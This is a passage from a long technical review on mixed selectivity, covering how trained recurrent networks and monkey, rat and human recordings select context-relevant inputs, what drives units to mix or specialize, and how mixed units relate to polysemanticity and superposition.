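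The team then trained a recurrent network on a version of the task. Every unit received noisy motion and colour inputs and two context inputs. Training continued until a weighted sum of the units' responses ended at +1 for one choice and −1 for the other. The design did not weaken the irrelevant input before it entered the network.

To find out how the trained network solved the task, Mante and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same when there is no sensory input. In each context, the fixed points lay roughly along a line in the choice direction. Such a line is called a line attractor because activity pushed off it soon returns. The position of the activity along the line stores the evidence collected so far.

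Two numbers are enough to show how selection works. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it in some other direction. After a brief pulse of input, they change according to

dx/dt = k·y and dy/dt = −y,

where k is 1 in the motion context and −1 in the colour context. While y fades to zero, it shifts x by k times its starting value. Suppose a motion pulse adds 1 to both x and y, and a colour pulse adds 1 to x and −1 to y:

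| Pulse | Context | (x, y) just after the pulse | (x, y) after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | motion | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Motion | colour | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | motion | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | colour | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

Each pulse has the same immediate effect in both contexts. The network then doubles the movement along the line if the pulse is relevant and cancels it otherwise. The final shift is the pulse's x value plus k times its y value, which is the dot product of the pulse with (1, k). Mante and colleagues call (1, k) the selection vector. In the motion context it is (1, 1), which is at right angles to the colour pulse.

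The network's weights are the same in both contexts, so k changes through the units' curved output functions. The context input moves each unit to a different part of its curve, where a small change in input has a larger or smaller effect on the output. Context therefore changes how strongly units influence each other. These changes resemble the gains in the module of Zeng and colleagues, but they act on the feedback between units.

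If a filter blocked colour before it reached the network, a colour pulse in the motion context would leave both numbers at zero throughout. The final position would match the table, but a recording made just after the pulse would show the difference.

In this example, a unit's class can change within a trial. Just after a motion pulse, the response of a unit that follows x has risen by 1 in both contexts, so motion and context do not interact. After settling, the rise is 2 in the motion context and 0 in the colour context, so the unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity. A unit that follows y never shows an interaction. The number of nonlinear units therefore depends on when the experimenter measures them. If gains were applied to the input instead, the interaction would appear immediately.

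The trained network reproduced the main features of the recordings, including the gradual movement in the choice direction and the stable directions for motion and colour. However, the motion and colour signals in the monkeys faded before the dots disappeared, while those in the network lasted until the input stopped. Mante and colleagues suggest that the inputs to the prefrontal cortex weaken once the monkey has decided. Aoi and colleagues found that the population pattern first moved in a straight line as evidence accumulated and then rotated, which a straight line attractor alone does not explain.

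The mechanism does not require a perfect line attractor. A network trained only on strong stimuli without noise developed a single unstable point, from which activity drifted quickly to one of the two choices. This network still selected its inputs with a context-dependent selection vector.

### What a count of mixed units includes

Mante and colleagues did not count how many units in their network were mixed. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, did so for 20 trained networks of 256 units each. In their version of the task, the context cue appeared for 400 milliseconds and the dots followed after a delay of 800 milliseconds, so the network had to remember the rule. They report four kinds of mixed unit:

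| Unit responds to | Share of units |
|---|---|
| both context cues | 11.6% |
| both red and green | 11.3% |
| both directions of motion | 21.8% |
| a context cue and a sensory stimulus | 21.6% |

This definition is much broader than one based on an interaction. If a unit responds to both red and green, and colour is the only variable that affects it, it has pure selectivity, or none if the two responses are equal. Only the last group combines rule and stimulus, and even there the two effects can be additive. For example, a unit belongs to this group if it responds to the colour cue and then, more than a second later, to red dots, even if its response to the dots is the same under both rules and there is no interaction.

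The figure of 21.6 percent is therefore not comparable with the shares of nonlinear mixed neurons that Dang and colleagues found in monkeys.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the networks' population activity had nearly perpendicular choice directions in the two contexts, whereas the monkeys' activity had a single choice direction for both. Part of this difference may come from the methods. Zhang and colleagues used the direction in which activity varied most in each context, while Mante and colleagues used regression to find the direction in which activity varied with the choice.

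### Twenty tasks in one network

Yang and colleagues trained networks of 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks each to study how a population divides its units among many tasks. The tasks included two versions of the motion-or-colour task, looking towards a stimulus, looking away from it, and comparing two stimuli across a delay. Each task had its own input, which stayed on throughout each trial of that task.

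To measure how much a unit took part in a task, they calculated its task variance. For unit i and task A, this is

TV_i(A) = average over time of the variance of r_i across stimulus conditions,

where r_i is the unit's response without noise. A unit that responds identically to all the stimuli in a task has a task variance of zero, even if its response is strong. When the tasks were mixed together during training, the units formed about 15 groups, each active in a particular set of tasks. Silencing a group mainly impaired the tasks it served.

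Across 256 networks with different settings, the number of groups ranged from 2 to 30 and depended most on the units' activation function. More than 80 percent of networks with rectification or a smooth version of it had more than five groups. About 80 percent of networks whose activation function levels off at high input had only two, the smallest number the method could return.

To compare two tasks, Yang and colleagues used the fractional task variance,

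FTV = (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B)).

It is 1 for a unit that distinguishes stimuli only in task A, −1 for a unit that does so only in task B, and 0 for a unit that does so equally in both. The imaginary neurons used earlier to illustrate interactions show what this measure leaves out:

| Neuron | Rates for A and B in context 1 | Rates in context 2 | FTV | Interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
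| Additive | 5, 10 | 15, 20 | 0 | no |
| Doubling | 5, 10 | 10, 20 | −0.6 | yes |
| Reversed preference | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 0 | yes |
| Single conjunction | 5, 5 | 5, 20 | −1 | yes |

A value near zero can come from a linear mixed neuron, a strongly nonlinear one, or one that ignores context. When Yang and colleagues call two tasks "mixed", they mean that the tasks share units, whether or not those units show interaction effects.

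### Why protecting old tasks improved the fit

In networks trained on all tasks at once, one group of units was active mainly in the first version of the motion-or-colour task, one mainly in the second, and one in both. Silencing the first group ruined performance on the first version only. The rule input for each version inhibited the group active mainly in the other, so these networks came close to gating the irrelevant feature.

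In the recordings of Mante and colleagues, the fractional task variances formed one broad peak around zero and did not show this division. Yang and colleagues got a closer match to these recordings when they trained networks on one task after another and used synaptic intelligence to protect the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Most units then took part in both versions, and only a few specialized.

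Networks trained in the same sequence but without protected weights still had three strong peaks, so the order of training was not enough to produce this result. In both cases, the two versions of the motion-or-colour task were mixed together in a single stage of training, so the match does not depend on learning one version before the other. It seems to depend mainly on how freely the weights can change, since networks in which only some of the weights could change also had a single main peak. A network that cannot build separate groups of units for a new pair of tasks has to reuse units that already serve other purposes.

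This is a plausible account of adult monkeys, which have been learning all their lives before an experiment begins. But noise could also produce some of the resemblance. Suppose a neuron's true task variance is 4 in one task and 0 in the other, which gives a fractional task variance of 1. If noise adds 2 to both estimates, the fractional task variance falls to (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Noise therefore moves the values of specialized neurons towards 0. Yang and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging the 36 combinations of motion and colour into four conditions, but their networks had no noise in this analysis.

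### Controls for a match

Training can explain a similarity between a network and the cortex only if an untrained network lacks it. Comparing trained and untrained networks matters more for counts of mixed units than for most measures, because even the random network in *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* had plenty of them. Zhang and colleagues compared their trained networks with 10,000 simulations of untrained ones and found that training made units more likely to fire one after another during the delay. They do not report the same comparison for their counts of mixed units.

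An untrained network also makes no meaningful choices, so its lack of choice signals is uninformative. A reservoir network, in which only the readout is trained, is a fairer control. If it performs as well as the fully trained network and contains as many mixed units, neither result required training the recurrent weights.

Yang and colleagues found that a network could score close to 75 percent on the motion-or-colour task by weighing both features equally and ignoring the context. It would be right on the half of trials where the features agree and at chance on the rest. The team therefore excluded networks that scored below 80 percent from the comparison with monkeys.

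To separate the properties of single units from those of the population, Yang and colleagues ran another control in which they multiplied each network's activity by a random rotation. This preserves the population geometry but replaces every unit with a weighted sum of all units. The distributions of fractional task variance changed clearly, so a network can match the cortex in its population geometry and still distribute the tasks across its units quite differently.

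### A signal that does not affect the choice

In the two-number example, a motion pulse in the colour context leaves a clear trace at first but no lasting effect on the choice. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, looked for such signals in trained networks and in the recordings of Mante and colleagues. They described the activity of many units with a small circuit of eight nodes:

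y = Qx and dx/dt = −x + max(0, w_rec x + w_in u).

Here y lists the units' responses, x the nodes' activity and u the inputs. There are two nodes each for context, motion, colour and choice. The matrix Q makes each unit's response a weighted sum of the nodes' activity, and w_rec contains the connections between nodes. The fit adjusts all these weights so that the circuit reproduces the responses and makes the right choices. In this description, units can have complicated selectivity just because they add up the nodes' activity, and the interactions arise between the nodes.

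For a network of 50 units, the circuit accounted for 96 percent of the variance in activity. Each context node inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature. Langdon and Engel tested this by weakening the pattern of connections in the full network that corresponded to the inhibition from the motion context to colour. The network's choices in the motion context then began to depend on colour, as the circuit predicted. They then trained 200 networks from different random starting points. The fitted circuits fell into three clusters that differed in how evenly they treated the stimuli, but all suppressed the irrelevant feature.

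This appears to contradict the finding that irrelevant signals persist. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read motion from the network's activity, and the motion signal was equally strong in both contexts. But pushing the activity in the decoder's direction hardly changed the network's choices, while a push of the same size in the direction of the circuit's motion nodes shifted them considerably. Two networks could therefore contain the same decodable signal and use it differently, or one might not use it at all.

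Both kinds of signal were also present in the monkey recordings. Using the fitted circuit, Langdon and Engel found motion and colour signals that weakened when they were irrelevant. When they removed the connections between nodes, they instead found signals that were less suppressed, as in the earlier analyses. They could not stimulate the monkeys' neurons to test which signals affected behaviour, so they examined errors on trials where motion and colour pointed to opposite choices. In both monkeys, the irrelevant signal was less suppressed when the monkey chose wrongly. This supports a link to behaviour, but it is a correlation. The circuit also explained only 11 percent of the total variance in one monkey's recordings and 7 percent in the other's.

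To test whether the task alone determined the circuit, the researchers shuffled the neural responses between conditions and fitted new circuits that still had to perform the task. The resulting connections varied much more than those fitted to the real data. The recordings therefore constrained the circuit, although other kinds of model might fit them just as well.

### Different mechanisms behind the same behaviour

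Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, worked out which mechanisms are possible if the choice is stored on a line attractor. A pulse of input i moves the activity along the line by s·i, where s is the selection vector. The pulse must have a larger effect when it is relevant, and the difference between the contexts can be split into two parts:

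s_rel·i_rel − s_irr·i_irr = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī.

A bar marks the average of the two contexts, and Δ marks the relevant value minus the irrelevant one. The term s̄·Δi measures the effect of changing the input, and Δs·ī the effect of changing the recurrent dynamics. Pagan and colleagues split the change in the input further, into a direct part along the choice line and an indirect part at right angles to it. The earlier example can be adapted to show each mechanism in pure form for a motion pulse of (1, 1) in the relevant context:

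| What changes when motion is irrelevant | Selection vector | Pulse | Difference between contexts along the line, at once | After settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent dynamics | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Input, indirectly | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Input, directly | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

All three mechanisms lead to the same choice. They differ in when the contexts separate, and only a direct change of input separates them immediately.

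When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on the task, most relied on changes in the recurrent dynamics, as the network of Mante and colleagues had. They then constructed networks with every possible mixture of the three mechanisms, of which training had produced only a small range. These networks also performed the task well, and their average population patterns all closely resembled those in the monkey recordings. The match between Mante and colleagues' network and the recordings therefore showed that recurrent selection could explain the data, but it was not evidence for that mechanism over the others.

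Mante and colleagues' method of analysis had also made them more likely to find the effect of context in the recurrent dynamics. They described their network by each unit's summed input, before the output curve is applied. In that description, a sensory pulse adds the same amount in both contexts, so any difference has to appear in the recurrent dynamics. Pagan and colleagues used the units' output instead. If the context pushes a rectified unit's summed input far below zero, a pulse no longer changes the unit's output, and they count this as a change in the input. The two descriptions can apply to the same network. In Pagan and colleagues' scheme, the idealized circuit of Langdon and Engel works entirely by indirect changes of input, although Langdon and Engel also found a context-dependent selection vector in their trained networks.

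Monkey recordings have not settled whether context changes the recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex or its inputs. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted prefrontal responses equally well with a model whose recurrent dynamics changed with context and one whose inputs changed slightly.

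To get better evidence on timing, Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a similar task with sounds. High or low clicks came from the left or right at random times for 1.3 seconds, and the rats had to judge either which side or which pitch was more common. The team recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. Averaged over trials, the population patterns in the frontal orienting fields, which may correspond to the monkey's frontal eye fields, resembled those from the monkeys. Because the team knew exactly when each click came, they could estimate how the effect of a single click developed in each context.

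In some rats the contexts separated almost at once, and in others only gradually. The speed could also differ between side and pitch in the same rat. These differences predicted behaviour. If the contexts separate slowly, a pulse just before the decision has too little time to be selected, so context should affect its influence less than that of an earlier pulse. If they separate at once, the timing of the pulse should not matter. Across rats and features, the neural and behavioural measures of this timing had a correlation of −0.73, negative as the theory predicted. The team used pulses from different halves of the trial for the two measures, so shared noise is unlikely to explain the result.

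The method cannot distinguish changes in the recurrent dynamics from indirect changes in input, because both take time to appear. But it does show that animals with similar performance can select their inputs in different ways, so a network that matches the average animal may not match any individual. Mante and colleagues studied only two monkeys, and even those differed in how their prefrontal cortex represented colour.

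## What makes trained units mix or specialize

The 1,000 networks that Pagan and colleagues trained used only a small range of the mechanisms that could have solved their task. Which solutions training favours depends on choices that are easy to overlook, such as the size of the starting weights, the form of the input and any penalty on activity.

Researchers use "specialized" in two senses. In studies of context-dependent tasks, a specialized unit is usually one that is active in only one context. If that unit also distinguishes stimuli, it has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because its stimulus preference disappears in the other context. In theories of efficient coding, a specialized neuron responds to only one variable, so it has pure selectivity. A network can therefore become more specialized in the first sense without losing any nonlinear mixed selectivity.

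### Large and small starting weights

A training step that adds 0.1 to a weight hardly alters one that starts at 3, but makes one that starts at 0.01 eleven times as large. A network with large random weights already has varied hidden responses, so it can learn a task mainly by adjusting its readout, while its hidden units stay close to their random start. This is called lazy training. If the starting weights are small, the hidden responses are weak at first and the task determines how they grow, which is called rich training. Scaling up a network's output also makes it train lazily, and scaling it down makes its hidden features change more, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

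In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) compared the two regimes without a Hebbian step. The task was like the one used for Hebbian gating, judging a blurred spot's horizontal or vertical position. Each network had 25 pixel inputs, two context inputs, 100 rectified hidden units and one output. They trained 30 networks at each starting scale, with the two contexts interleaved.

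| | Rich (starting scale 0.01) | Lazy (starting scale 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Components needed for 95 percent of variance | 6 | 9 |
| Components needed for full accuracy | 3 | 8 |
| Learning | slower | up to ten times faster |
| Tolerance of input noise | higher | lower |

The lazy and rich networks also arranged their hidden patterns differently. The lazy networks mostly kept the arrangement of the inputs. A spot at position (x, y) produced a pattern of roughly (x, y, 1) in the first context and (x, y, −1) in the second, so the patterns formed two parallel grids. In the rich networks, the patterns were closer to (x, 0, 1) and (0, y, −1). These networks kept the relevant coordinate in each context and flattened the irrelevant one, and the two relevant coordinates lay on perpendicular axes. Flesch and colleagues call this arrangement orthogonal.

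In the orthogonal arrangement, a readout that adds the first two numbers gives the right answer in both contexts. No linear readout of the two grids can do the same, so a lazy network has to rely on the smaller nonlinear differences that its random units add. This probably explains why the lazy network needed almost all its components.

Other tasks give similar results. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), rich networks trained on exclusive-or formed low-dimensional hidden patterns, while lazy ones formed high-dimensional patterns that were nearly at right angles for different inputs. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) reports that dimensionality was also much lower with smaller starting weights in recurrent networks that learned tasks in sequence. Dividing the network into modules affected its patterns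 in the rich regime but made little difference in the lazy one. Building in separate modules may therefore have no effect if the starting weights are too large.

### Human brain scans and monkey neurons

To see which arrangement the brain uses, Flesch and colleagues taught 32 people a version of the task with pictures of trees. In one context, leaf density determined whether a tree would grow, and in the other, branch density did. Training raised accuracy from 64 to 88 percent. The buttons for "plant" and "don't plant" swapped at random between trials so that the researchers would not mistake brain activity from finger movements for a signal about the tree.

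The team then scanned 31 of the participants with functional MRI. For every pair of conditions, they measured how different the two activity patterns were, and compared these differences with those predicted by each candidate arrangement. The table shows t statistics across participants, where a higher value means a more reliable fit:

| Region | Grid | Orthogonal | Branch density only |
|---|---|---|---|
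| Early visual cortex | 3.46 | 1.76 | 4.74 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.60 | 8.18 | 0.19 |
| Posterior parietal cortex | 1.31 | 7.77 | −0.35 |
| Mid-cingulate cortex | 1.08 | 7.17 | −0.50 |

The rich solution clearly fitted patterns in the frontal and parietal regions best. People whose prefrontal patterns fitted it better also separated the two rules more cleanly in their choices (rank correlation 0.38).

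Raw dimensionality, by contrast, was lowest in early visual cortex. Explaining 95 percent of the variance took nine components there, 15 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 19 in the other two regions. Flesch and colleagues found that the orthogonal arrangement appeared reliably with only two components, and that keeping more than six brought no further benefit. The task signal was therefore low-dimensional, but this doesn't show whether the remaining components contain scanner noise or signals unrelated to the task.

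The team reanalyzed the single-neuron recordings of Mante and colleagues, using activity from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the dots appeared. In monkey A, the orthogonal arrangement fitted best. A linear readout could identify the relevant feature, but its result for the irrelevant one just missed significance (p = 0.064). In the other monkey, F, an arrangement based on colour alone fitted best, so the support for rich training in monkeys comes from one animal.

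Mante and colleagues had stressed that irrelevant signals reach the prefrontal cortex. Timing partly explains the difference. Monkey A's patterns looked more like a grid early in the trial and became orthogonal in the second half. Flesch and colleagues reproduced this change by adding recurrence to their model, so that the signal for the irrelevant feature built up more slowly and then faded during the delay.

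### How units learn to ignore a feature

In the rich networks, many hidden units had opposing weights from the two context inputs, as in the Hebbian model. For example, a unit might respond with max(0, x + 2) in the first context and max(0, x − 2) in the second, where x runs from −2 to 2. Its response rises with x in the first context and is zero in the second. If the network connects only horizontal position to units like this one, and only vertical position to units with the opposite context weights, the irrelevant feature never reaches the output.

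These opposing weights developed during ordinary training, and a unit's random initial weights seemed to determine its role. Units that began with strong positive weights from both contexts kept them and stayed active in both.

In rich networks, up to about 60 percent of hidden units responded in only one task. Most of the other active units applied a single compromise boundary to both tasks. When Flesch and colleagues silenced the task-specific units, accuracy fell to about 70 percent, but silencing the others had no effect. In lazy networks, silencing either group had a similar effect.

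In monkey A, about 65 percent of the responsive neurons were selective for colour in the colour task or for motion in the motion task, with a strong bias towards colour. This is compatible with the single broad peak that Yang and colleagues found in the fractional task variance of neurons in these recordings, because that measure compares how much a neuron's activity varies in the two tasks, regardless of which feature it encodes. A neuron whose activity varies with colour in one task and equally with motion in the other has a fractional task variance of zero, although it encodes only the relevant feature in each task.

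### Other training choices with similar effects

Flesch and colleagues do not present the starting weights as a model of real synapses. A penalty on large weights turned a network with a lazy start into a rich one, so a slow decay of connections in the brain could have the same effect. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) tested a penalty that drives many weights to zero. The weights' influence became more task-specific, mostly in the deepest layer, while the first layer continued to serve many tasks.

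The result of comparing a network with the brain can depend on which layer is used. Flesch and colleagues trained a deep image network on the tree pictures in the rich regime. Its early layers arranged the pictures in a grid, and its middle layers had the orthogonal arrangement. In its deep layers, "plant" and "don't plant" lay along the same direction in both contexts. In the lazy regime, no hidden layer's arrangement reflected the task.

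The activation function also affects whether units specialize. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), 74 percent of units specialized for one of two tasks when the activation function was a smooth version of rectification, compared with 30 percent when it was a curve that levels off.

The learning signal also affects whether units mix or specialize. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks on a context-dependent task either with rewards or by correcting their errors directly. Reward training produced two groups of units of about equal size, one for positive and one for negative evidence. Direct correction led to similar accuracy but less even groups. Most networks compared with monkeys were trained by direct correction, although the monkeys learned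 from juice rewards.

### When the input is already mixed

The blurred-spot network received each position in a simple form, with neighbouring spots activating neighbouring pixels. The prefrontal cortex may receive signals that other areas have already combined. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, varied this property of the input directly. Their stimuli had three two-valued features that mattered for the decision and four that never did, and one of two contexts was in force. The input was a blend:

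input = t · separate + (1 − t) · combined.

The "separate" part of the input is low-dimensional because each variable has its own direction, while the "combined" part has a direction for each full combination of values. A network with 200 rectified hidden units then learned 1 to 20 classifications at once, each using one random linear rule in the first context and another in the second.

With mostly separate input, the network formed groups of units that were active in one context and nearly silent in the other, however many classifications it had to learn. With mostly combined input, no such groups formed. If the network had to learn many classifications, the two contexts still occupied different subspaces, which could involve all the units. If it had to learn only a few, the hidden patterns had no particular organization by context.

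A counting argument explains why context is the natural way to divide the work. Because each rule is linear within a context, giving each context its own units always makes the whole problem solvable by a linear readout. Dividing the stimuli by one of their features instead works for some pairs of rules but fails for others. Johnston and Fusi calculated how many of these alternatives survive, assuming that each rule depends on a single feature. With three relevant features and P classifications, the expected number is

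3 · (2/3)^P.

This gives two alternatives for one classification and about 0.05 for ten. The more a network has to do in each context, the less likely it is that any division other than context will work.

With combined input, a linear readout can already solve the problem, so the hidden layer does not need to form context-specific groups. For input that blends combined and separate parts, Johnston and Fusi proposed that the part that allows faster learning determines whether these groups form. They trained separate networks on each part alone. The groups began to disappear at about the blend where learning from the combined part became faster. Removing the irrelevant features made the combined part easier to learn from, and the groups then disappeared at blends with more separate input.

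The argument about starting weights still applies. When Johnston and Fusi increased the spread of the starting weights from 0.001 to 0.8, the blend at which groups disappeared shifted, but the overall pattern remained. *When and why modular representations emerge*, their January 2026 revision, extends the claim from context-dependent behaviour to complex behaviour in general, again only for low-dimensional input.

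### Predictions for learning something new

The different arrangements should help with different kinds of later learning. Johnston and Fusi added a third context to trained networks. Networks trained on low-dimensional input learned it faster if it reused the rules of an old context. When its rules were new and random, the highest-dimensional input gave faster learning, though the advantage varied with the number of earlier classifications. Networks with low-dimensional input also performed better when an irrelevant feature took a value absent from training.

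This predicts that a monkey whose neurons divide into groups by context will learn related tasks quickly and struggle with unrelated ones. A monkey with an unorganized neural code should learn both kinds at the same rate, but may fail after small changes to the experiment.

Wójcik and colleagues provide a partial test, since their monkeys later had to learn the exclusive-or rule with two new colours. In the first three sessions with the new colours, the monkeys distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials better than in the first three with the original colours. Neurons' preferences for one colour's rule over the other's showed no significant correlation between the old and new pairs at first (−0.15), but were positively correlated after learning (0.37). These results fit the prediction for related contexts. But the monkeys had also had weeks of extra practice with the procedure by then,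 and no group learned an unrelated rule for comparison.

### Energy and combinations that never occur

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, show that mixing can arise even when a task does not need it, because it saves energy. They consider neurons that must encode several variables so that a linear readout can recover them exactly. Firing rates cannot be negative, and the best code minimizes the sum of squared firing rates and squared weights.

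A neuron that encodes the sum of two variables needs an offset large enough to keep its rate from falling below zero. Suppose the variables average zero and are uncorrelated. If b is the offset of the mixed neuron and b₁ and b₂ are those of two pure neurons that would replace it, mixing is cheaper when

b² < b₁² + b₂².

If both variables can reach their minimums at the same time, the mixed neuron needs an offset of b = b₁ + b₂, and b² is always larger than the right-hand side. If they never do, a smaller offset is enough.

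For example, an imaginary animal keeps track of the drops of juice on its left, x, and on its right, y. Each can be 0, 1 or 2. In one experiment all nine combinations are equally common. In the other, at least one side always has exactly one drop, which leaves five combinations. The amounts are uncorrelated in both experiments. Two pure neurons can encode them as x and y. Two mixed neurons can encode their sum and their difference, each divided by √2 so that the weights have the same total size:

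| Combinations that occur | Mixed neurons | Energy of mixed pair | Energy of pure pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| all nine | (x + y)/√2 and (x − y + 2)/√2 | 5.33 | 3.33 |
| five, with one drop on at least one side | (x + y − 1)/√2 and (x − y + 1)/√2 | 1.80 | 2.80 |

The energy is the average of the squared rates, summed over the two neurons. Without the four extreme combinations, the sum never falls below 1 and the difference never falls below −1, so both mixed neurons can fire less. When those combinations are added, the pure pair uses less energy than the mixed pair. The animal needs the same information in both experiments, and no readout requires an interaction.

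Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact condition for when neurons should be pure, which applies to any set of combinations, including correlated ones. If all the corners (combinations of extreme values) occur, pure neurons are always best, whatever the size of the weight penalty. The proof covers linear networks, but nonlinear ones followed the same trend. One rectified network was trained to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where in that region it was. When training penalized energy, its hidden units specialized in one variable or the other. Removing corner combinations from the training data made the units mix the two variables, but removing the diagonal did not.

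The theory also offers an explanation for the conflicting results of two experiments on grid cells. The cells mixed position with reward in the experiment where rewards stayed in fixed places for a day, but kept a pure code for position in the one where rewards were sometimes scattered at random. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks on both arrangements. The units stayed pure as long as some training rooms had scattered rewards and mixed only when every room had fixed ones.

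Mixed selectivity can also appear when the experimenter overlooks a variable. In another simulation, each unit tracked one of three objects whose positions were correlated. An analysis that included only two of the objects classed the units that tracked the third as mixed.

These accounts explain some kinds of prefrontal mixing better than others. The juice neurons are linear mixed, so saving energy could explain cells in which the effects of different variables simply add. Saving energy is less likely to explain strong interactions between stimulus and context, because most monkey experiments present every stimulus in every context. The theory also leaves out tasks like exclusive-or, which can't be solved without an interaction. *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence*, Dorrell's earlier version of the work, applied the idea to prefrontal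 working memory, where two remembered items sometimes occupy perpendicular subspaces and sometimes do not. The later paper uses the grid-cell experiments instead.

### Noise and energy in the monkeys' own task

Energy also affects whether a network keeps information it does not need. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* describes recurrent networks of 50 units trained on the exclusive-or task of Wójcik and colleagues, with varying levels of noise and penalties on firing. The width of the shape was irrelevant throughout the task, and the colour was irrelevant until the shape appeared.

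With little noise and a small penalty, a linear readout could identify both signals from the firing rates. With medium noise and a medium penalty, both signals were weak, although the networks still solved the task. The task required colour later, so the networks could not discard it altogether. Colour signals tended to keep units below their firing threshold, where the signals could influence later activity without changing the current rates.

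In the networks with medium noise and a medium penalty, decoding of width and of early colour fell with learning, as in the monkeys. Networks whose input weights started large or at zero did not match the monkeys. With large weights, decoding was at its ceiling from the first trial and hardly changed, and with zero weights, there was no early signal for learning to reduce.

### Which regime the monkey recordings favour

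The dimensionality of 24 that Rigotti and colleagues found in the sequence task is only weak evidence that prefrontal cortex resembles a lazy network or one with highly combined input, because nothing in that task was irrelevant. In recall, each sequence of objects needed its own response, so even a rich network would have had to keep the sequences apart. Flesch and colleagues suggest that high-dimensional codes suit tasks with little to generalize, such as remembering a few unrelated pictures. Consistent with this, Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues (2020) found in *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex* that prefrontal dimensionality across blocks was higher when monkeys learned the values of new pairs of objects than when they learned the values of actions, and that patterns were less similar between blocks.

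Bernardi and colleagues reported both high dimensionality and generalization, which favours a regime between two extremes. A fully random code does not generalize, and a code that keeps only the answer has few dimensions. After learning many classifications, the networks of Johnston and Fusi also combined high dimensionality with generalization within each context. Linear readouts generalized to new conditions and could perform arbitrary splits of the stimuli well above chance. However, random gains can produce the same combination, so its presence does not prove that training shaped the code.

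The exclusive-or recordings are stronger evidence for rich learning because they show random-looking selectivities changing into a code dominated by the rule. A purely lazy network would have kept its initial selectivities and changed only its readout. Wójcik and colleagues also found that feedforward networks trained with an energy cost ended up with units that responded mainly to the exclusive-or combination. Dang and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction, a rise in dimensionality for location, which does not fit a purely lazy account either.

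Wójcik and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to how the monkeys learned. Their animals saw the whole task from the first session, and the width of the shapes never mattered. In many other laboratories, monkeys learn a task in parts or in alternating blocks. A feature that is useless in one block becomes essential in the next, so these animals have a reason to keep encoding it.

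## Mixed units, superposition and functions carried by subspaces

Researchers often try to explain an artificial network one unit at a time, by collecting the inputs that activate each unit most strongly and looking for what those inputs share. Mixed units are hard to label this way because their responses depend on context or on other features of the input. Even an apparently clear label is weak evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September review (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2021 study in which the top inputs for random directions in a layer's activity looked coherent about as often as those for trained units.

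### Mixed, polysemantic and superposed

Mixed selectivity is one of three terms for units that serve more than one function, and papers often use the three interchangeably. It describes how a unit responds to combinations of the variables in an experiment. For example, the unit max(0, a + c − 1) has mixed selectivity because it responds only to object A under the reversed pairing.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated properties of its input. For example, a unit in a language model might respond to both French text and any mention of a dog.

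Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. In the review's smallest example, a layer consists of one number, h, and stores two features that are each absent (0) or present (1). The layer computes h = f₁ − f₂, and a readout estimates the features as max(0, h) and max(0, −h):

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | h | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
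| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

The readout fails only when both features are present. If each is present on a tenth of inputs, independently of the other, both are present on one input in 100, and the readout explains 89 percent of each feature's variance. This figure approaches 100 percent as the features become rarer. A linear readout explains at most 50 percent of the variance, however rare the features are.

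In this example the layer only adds and subtracts, and the readout is nonlinear. In Rigotti and colleagues' account of prefrontal cortex, the neurons are nonlinear instead, which allows a linear readout to succeed. The two ideas also address different problems, since nonlinear mixing spreads a few variables over many dimensions and superposition fits many features into a few dimensions.

Each of the following cases has one of the three properties without the other two:

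| Case | Unrelated properties in one unit | Nonlinear mixed selectivity | More features than dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units carry the sum and the difference of "French" and "dog" | yes | no | no |
| A unit responds only to object A under the reversed pairing | no | yes | no |
| A one-unit layer rises for rightward motion and falls for leftward motion | no | no | yes |

If a code has two features and one unit for each, rotating it by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features. The features still lie at right angles, so a linear readout recovers them exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues use this rotation to show that polysemantic units do not imply superposition. Polysemantic units also occur in layers large enough to give each feature its own unit, because random starting weights can place several features on the same unit and training may leave them there.

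The third case uses the code h = f₁ − f₂. Its two features are so closely related that most physiologists would say the unit is tuned to horizontal motion. If horizontal motion is the only feature, the layer has no superposition. Superposition therefore depends on how the researcher describes the input, as does the class of a mixed neuron.

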